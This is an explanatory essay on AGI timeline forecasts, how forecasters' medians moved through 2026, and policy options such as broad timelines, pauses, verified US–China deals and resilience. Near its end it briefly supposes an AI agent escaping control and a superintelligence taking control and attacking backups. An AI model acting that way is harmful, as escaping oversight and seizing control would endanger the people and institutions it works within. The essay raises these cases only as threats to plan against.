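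The group's largest numerical error was its forecast of public attention, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. The 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey made the same mistake, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's top problem. The AI Futures Project wonders whether it picked a bad measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year ago. That is plausible, because people can want AI to slow down, as majorities did in the 2026 polls, and still worry more about prices or immigration.

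Company leaders have made bolder predictions, and many of them have missed. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 well-known predictions it tracks. One came true, that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025, and four failed. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

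Todd is much kinder to the company leaders. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that listeners should have expected anything promised in six months to take six to 18. The two verdicts differ partly because the Ledger collects the loudest predictions and counts a late success as a failure. Altman's prediction may be a late success, since by 2026 one in five American workers had handed AI a task that a colleague or contractor used to do. Musk's still hasn't come true a year after its deadline. Todd's rule also helps only with short forecasts, and nobody knows whether a leader's promise of superintelligence in two years means two years, six or 20.

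### How the medians have moved

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, and that none of the groups seemed especially reliable. The largest change was on Metaculus, where the mean forecast for AGI went from 50 years away to five within four years. The question's definition of AGI has problems, but it stayed the same, so it can't explain so large a change.

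For individual forecasters the history is more uneven.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Erdil's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| August 2021 | 2029 | |
| November 2023 | | about 2063 |
| Spring 2025 | 2028 | 2055, then 2045 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | |
| November 2026 | | 2040 |

The AI Futures Project guessed Kokotajlo's first two median dates from other forecasts he had made. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. That ten-point increase moved the estimated median by 20 years. When a distribution has a long tail, its median can move a long way without the forecaster changing her mind much.

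Other forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025, as Kokotajlo did. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 medians, including the Metaculus community's. Metaculus, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their forecasts later that year, and only Todd moved his earlier. Greenblatt wrote in August 2025, after GPT-5 came out, that he now thought full automation of AI research within three years was about half as likely as before. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their forecast moved it earlier. The forecasters define AGI differently, but this matters less when comparing one forecaster's estimates over time.

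The expert panel's forecasts have changed less. On Nate Silver's ten-level scale, the average level that experts expect AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Superforecasters, who had predicted slower progress than the experts on the questions that have since resolved, raised their average more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Should a forecaster revise in advance?

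When Matthew Barnett asked Erdil in 2025 why he didn't "update all the way", he was appealing to a rule of probability. A forecast should already include whatever the forecaster expects to learn. So

probability today = average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she is to hold each

Suppose Dana gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. She thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's models will impress her enough to raise this to 40%, and a 20% chance that they will disappoint her and lower it to 20%. Her expected forecast for next year is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%. Her beliefs already imply 36%, so she gains nothing by waiting a year to raise her forecast.

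The rule is about the average revision, which can differ from the most likely one. Suppose another forecaster's estimate is 20%. She sees a 90% chance of a quiet year, which would lower it to 17%, and a 10% chance of a breakthrough, which would raise it to 47%. The weighted average is still 20%, so she would be wrong to lower her estimate now, even though she will probably lower it next year.

The rule also doesn't apply to median dates. If someone thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, her median wait never changes, so her median date moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI. She can predict this shift, and it doesn't mean she made a mistake. It also makes it more striking that so many medians have moved earlier.

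Even so, several revisions in the same direction are fairly weak evidence that a forecaster is biased. Erdil has made three, all towards earlier dates. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Similar revisions by many forecasters add less evidence than they seem to, because the forecasters were all reacting to the same AI models. ChatGPT could have surprised them all even if none of them had good reason to expect it.

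Repeated underestimates of the same quantity are harder to excuse. Forecasters who kept underestimating benchmark scores and revenue could have corrected this simply by extending the recent trend. Todd says he corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. But forecasters can also overcorrect. If a forecaster had seen the revisions of 2023 and 2024 and moved further in the same direction, expecting more to follow, most of her colleagues would have thought she was moving the wrong way throughout 2025.

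### Do these results count against 2050?

In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about equally well. Epoch AI, which compared the two groups, found that those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. This is a reason to doubt the common conclusion that a median of 2050 for broad automation must be wrong because AI has beaten most forecasts of its test scores. Someone can expect fast progress on tests and a late date for automation if they think the tests measure the wrong thing, which Epoch AI describes as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil.

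Forecasters who expect automation to come late fall into two groups, and the results affect them differently. One group expects AI to improve slowly at everything, while the other expects it to do well on tests long before it can do most jobs. A reader could start by giving 30% to early automation and 35% to each of the late views, and then estimate how likely the results of the past two years were under each view.

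| View | Before | Chance of such results | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad automation comes early | 30% | 70% | 46% |
| Late, because AI improves slowly at everything | 35% | 10% | 8% |
| Late, because tests are a poor guide to jobs | 35% | 60% | 46% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The slow-at-everything view loses nearly all its probability, most of which goes to the other two views in similar shares. The combined probability of the two late views falls from 70% to 54%. A reader who started with a median near 2050 should move it earlier, and how much earlier depends mostly on why she chose 2050.

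Revenue is better evidence against the late dates than test scores are, because customers pay for work they find useful. Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, and more useful at the rate people with long ones predict. The revenue figures don't fit his claim about usefulness. But revenue of $100 billion a year is only 0.5% of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimates remote workers earn. The absence of large effects on GDP and jobs doesn't favor either side, because both expected it.

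The forecasts scored so far also included hardly any about messy work, such as dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Robert Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), counts the difference between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in the field. The best attempts to measure it are still odd experiments, such as a real café and shop where AI managers handle these tasks. The scores don't show whom to believe about catastrophe either. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk were all close to zero.

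The panel's median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2030 and AGI to arrive 20 years later. If AI reaches the eight-hour mark at the end of 2026, as METR's recent results roughly suggest, the revised date for AGI depends on why the experts were wrong. If the other 20 years were for problems unrelated to the time horizon, AGI moves only to about 2047. But the experts may have underestimated the speed of progress in general. They expected the first stage to take about four years and it would have taken about eight months, so at the same rate the remaining 20 years would take a little over three, and AGI would arrive around 2030. The forecasts scored so far don't show which explanation is right, because none of them covered the period between the eight-hour mark and AGI.

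## What should be done if either date could be right?

Nobody can yet say whether transformative AI is three years away or 25, but governments, companies and researchers have to plan for it anyway. Waiting for a clearer answer won't help much. In his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be possible.

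### The case for broad timelines

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines, with their probability spread over many years, rather than short or long ones. His own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Ord's main reason for keeping a wide range of dates is that well-informed people keep disagreeing. Anyone confident of a narrow range has to think that people who know as much as she does are very unlikely to see the question more clearly than she does, although about half the time they do. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence. Ord's other reason is that most forecasters are unsure themselves. Even Kokotajlo's 80% interval stretched past 2050. Ord thinks averaging the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable choice for a reader.

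One objection is that a wide distribution lets a forecaster avoid weighing the evidence. A commenter on the Forethought essay thought Ord should have narrowed his range at least to something like Lifland's, and suspected that his late dates came from weak sources. Using Lifland's range wouldn't have narrowed Ord's much, since Lifland's 90% point for the Automated Coder was 2085. But the objection is partly right, because giving every expert equal weight makes sense only if they are equally likely to be right, and the past two years count against anyone who expected AI to improve slowly at everything. Ord recorded his latest figure on July 2, 2026, before AI solved two Millennium Prize problems, so he might give an earlier date now.

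Toby Ord explains why he allows for late dates in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Computing power for AI grew quickly partly because companies redirected existing chip production to it, which they can't do forever. And many skills have no answer that a computer can check. For example, an AI trained to run a café by the method that worked for mathematics would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one.

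Ord told Wiblin that not knowing the date obliges people to prepare for every date that experts find credible. This answers another objection, that "we don't know" invites people to relax. He imagines a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or only after ten. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it makes only that plan and the eruption comes in ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. Ord is "also very worried about short timelines" and can't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He thinks some of his colleagues are overconfident about early dates, but that governments make the bigger mistake by giving those dates too little weight.

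### Quick projects and slow ones

Some of the most useful work takes years to have an effect, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He estimates that a new book takes about five years to have a real effect, and that there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving first. A new book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later.

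A funder choosing between a quick project and a slow one can make the same calculation. Suppose the quick one takes two years and produces 10 units of benefit, while the slow one takes eight years and produces 30. Either is worthless if transformative AI arrives before it finishes.

| Distribution | AI arrives within 2 years | AI arrives within 8 years | Value of quick project | Value of slow project |
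|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 85% | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Late | 3% | 15% | 9.7 | 25.5 |
| Equal mixture | 21.5% | 50% | 7.9 | 15.0 |

If the funder is sure the early distribution is right, she should choose the quick project. If she gives each distribution a 50% chance, the slow project is nearly twice as good, even though it has about an even chance of finishing too late. She loses only 1.5 units by choosing the slow project if the early distribution is right, but 15.8 by choosing the quick project if the late one is right.

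This result depends on how much more the slow project would achieve. In the mixed case, the slow project has to be worth at least 1.6 times as much as the quick one. Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value because AI could come first, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. His best example is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to give part of their income to effective charities, and which more than 10,000 people have joined. But most new organizations never grow like that, and every slow project that began in 2009 has had time to finish.

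Greenblatt, in a comment on the essay, agreed with much of it but still thinks most people should focus on early arrival. He gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also thinks the same work does more good if AI comes early, because fewer people are doing it, the world will have changed less by the time it matters, and the danger is greater. In the example, the quick project matches the slow one in the mixed case if the quick project's results are about 3.4 times as valuable under the early distribution. If an early arrival makes the slow project's results more valuable by the same factor, that factor has to be more than ten.

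Ord accepts that work on early arrival is more neglected, and says this neglect sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. How much leverage people have is still disputed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each date from the leverage people would have if it were right, and questions whether early dates always give them more.

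Greenblatt adds that work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less often useful if AI comes early. That seems right for protecting AI models from theft, but some work is useful only if AI arrives around a particular date. Ord's example is building a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

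Ord recommends that people specialize, with some working on what can be done in a year and others on what takes a decade, so that somebody is preparing for each plausible date without anyone having to hedge against them all. The first few people to work on a neglected date will usually achieve more than the next few hundred who join a crowded one. Ord suspects that the people already working on AI's risks may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on an early date.

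### Preparing for a "long" timeline

A reader who rejects every early date still has reason to start preparing. Before ChatGPT, people with long timelines said there was no sign of very advanced AI in the next 30 years, so preparing for it would waste time. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, thinks that was a sensible position to debate, but says that by the time she wrote, many skeptics expected human-level AI within about 20 years, which had once counted as a short timeline. The preparations she lists include better ways to measure what AI can do, alignment research, independent checks on AI companies, international agreement about safety, and more technical expertise in government.

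A commenter objected that long timelines have shortened only among people Toner knows in technology. The expert panel's forecast is partial evidence against this, because the panel included economists and superforecasters and its conditional median was still near 2050. If preparation takes 15 years, the panel's figures imply that a government starting in 2026 has a little over a 20% chance of finishing too late, compared with about 40% if it waits until 2035.

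Some institutions already plan for several futures at once. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organizations mapped two very different economic futures and looked for actions worth taking in 2026 in either case. In June, the British Government Office for Science published its own set of possible futures, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Those scenarios help with planning for early dates, but 2030 is too soon to show what a country would need if AI arrived in 2045.

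### Should AI companies pause now?

According to Patel, Christiano thinks the leading companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also wants alignment to be ready before they resume. He wants them to stop now because a theft by China during an intelligence explosion could leave them unable to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

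The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces Plan A, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo set out four principles:

- Countries slow AI research enough to prevent an intelligence explosion.
- Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models.
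- Many companies and countries get access to advanced AI, so that no small group controls it.
- If the deal collapses, countries destroy the data centers built since it began.

The last principle is there because chips would pile up during a slowdown. Without it, a new race could start with 10 or 100 times as much computing power as the old one.

Plan A still lets AI transform the economy. In the scenario, research pauses in the mid-2030s, once AI matches top human experts, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would actually be good, even if the audience probably won't listen.

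The interview's timetable, which has a president deciding to seek the deal in 2028 or 2029, may already be too slow. By November, Kokotajlo thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. If that happens, the explosion the deal is meant to prevent could start before negotiations begin.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The reason is presumably the one in Patel's heading for their conversation, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake". Ord also expects agreement to become easier if progress is gradual, because people will be able to see the danger in existing systems instead of having to extrapolate.

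The risk in waiting to attempt a pause is that an intelligence explosion comes first. Suppose a pause attempted now has a 20% chance of holding, and one attempted in three years would have a 40% chance if no explosion had happened by then. Erdil puts the chance of an explosion in that time at 10–20%, so waiting would give a 32–36% chance of a pause that holds, and he should wait. Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%, so waiting would give less than a 20% chance, and he should try now. The two could agree about everything except the date and still disagree about when to attempt a pause. The 20% and 40% figures are invented, and the calculation holds only if a failed attempt would rule out a second one. If it wouldn't, Erdil has much less reason to wait.

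Other critics object to a pause at any date. When Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training frontier AI, the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). His objection will get stronger as computing gets cheaper, but for now it seems exaggerated. Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one.

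The forum user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would never end, because AI progress depends on investment and investors who lost confidence might not come back. This is nearly the opposite of the worry in Plan A about chips piling up. They can't both be the main danger, because investors who had given up on AI wouldn't keep paying for data centers. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a permanent halt is unlikely. She compares fearing one to being on fire and not wanting the flames put out in case you can never get warm again. She thinks regulating too little would be far worse than regulating too much.

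### Which proposals depend on the date

A forecaster can support strong limits on AI without having an early median. Ord, whose median is 2038, wants a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause ends by default, while a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a good case for lifting it. He also thinks people give up too quickly on verifying a deal with China. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cut bombers in half and left the pieces on runways where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord suggests that countries could similarly destroy matching numbers of chips.

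| Proposal | If AI would otherwise arrive by 2030 | If AI would otherwise arrive around 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause algorithmic research now | May be the last chance to stop before an explosion | Might have to last decades, and would leave researchers studying models too weak to teach them much |
| Protect models and research secrets | Companies have to do it within months | Still necessary, with time to do it properly |
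| Verified deal between the US and China | Negotiators have to use inspection methods that already exist | Engineers can build better methods first, but inspectors may have many more sites to watch |
| Make society more resilient | Only quick measures finish in time | Institutions have time for deeper reform |

The date matters most for an immediate pause. For the other three, it mostly changes how quickly people have to act and which methods they can use.

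Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan emphasize resilience, which they call the most neglected defense against AI risks. A hospital that can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, for example, is better off whether the attacker is a criminal using AI in 2027 or an escaped agent in 2045. The value of resilience depends much more on the kind of danger than on the date. Backup systems help people recover from an attack that ends, but they would do little against a superintelligence that had taken control and could keep attacking until the backups failed.
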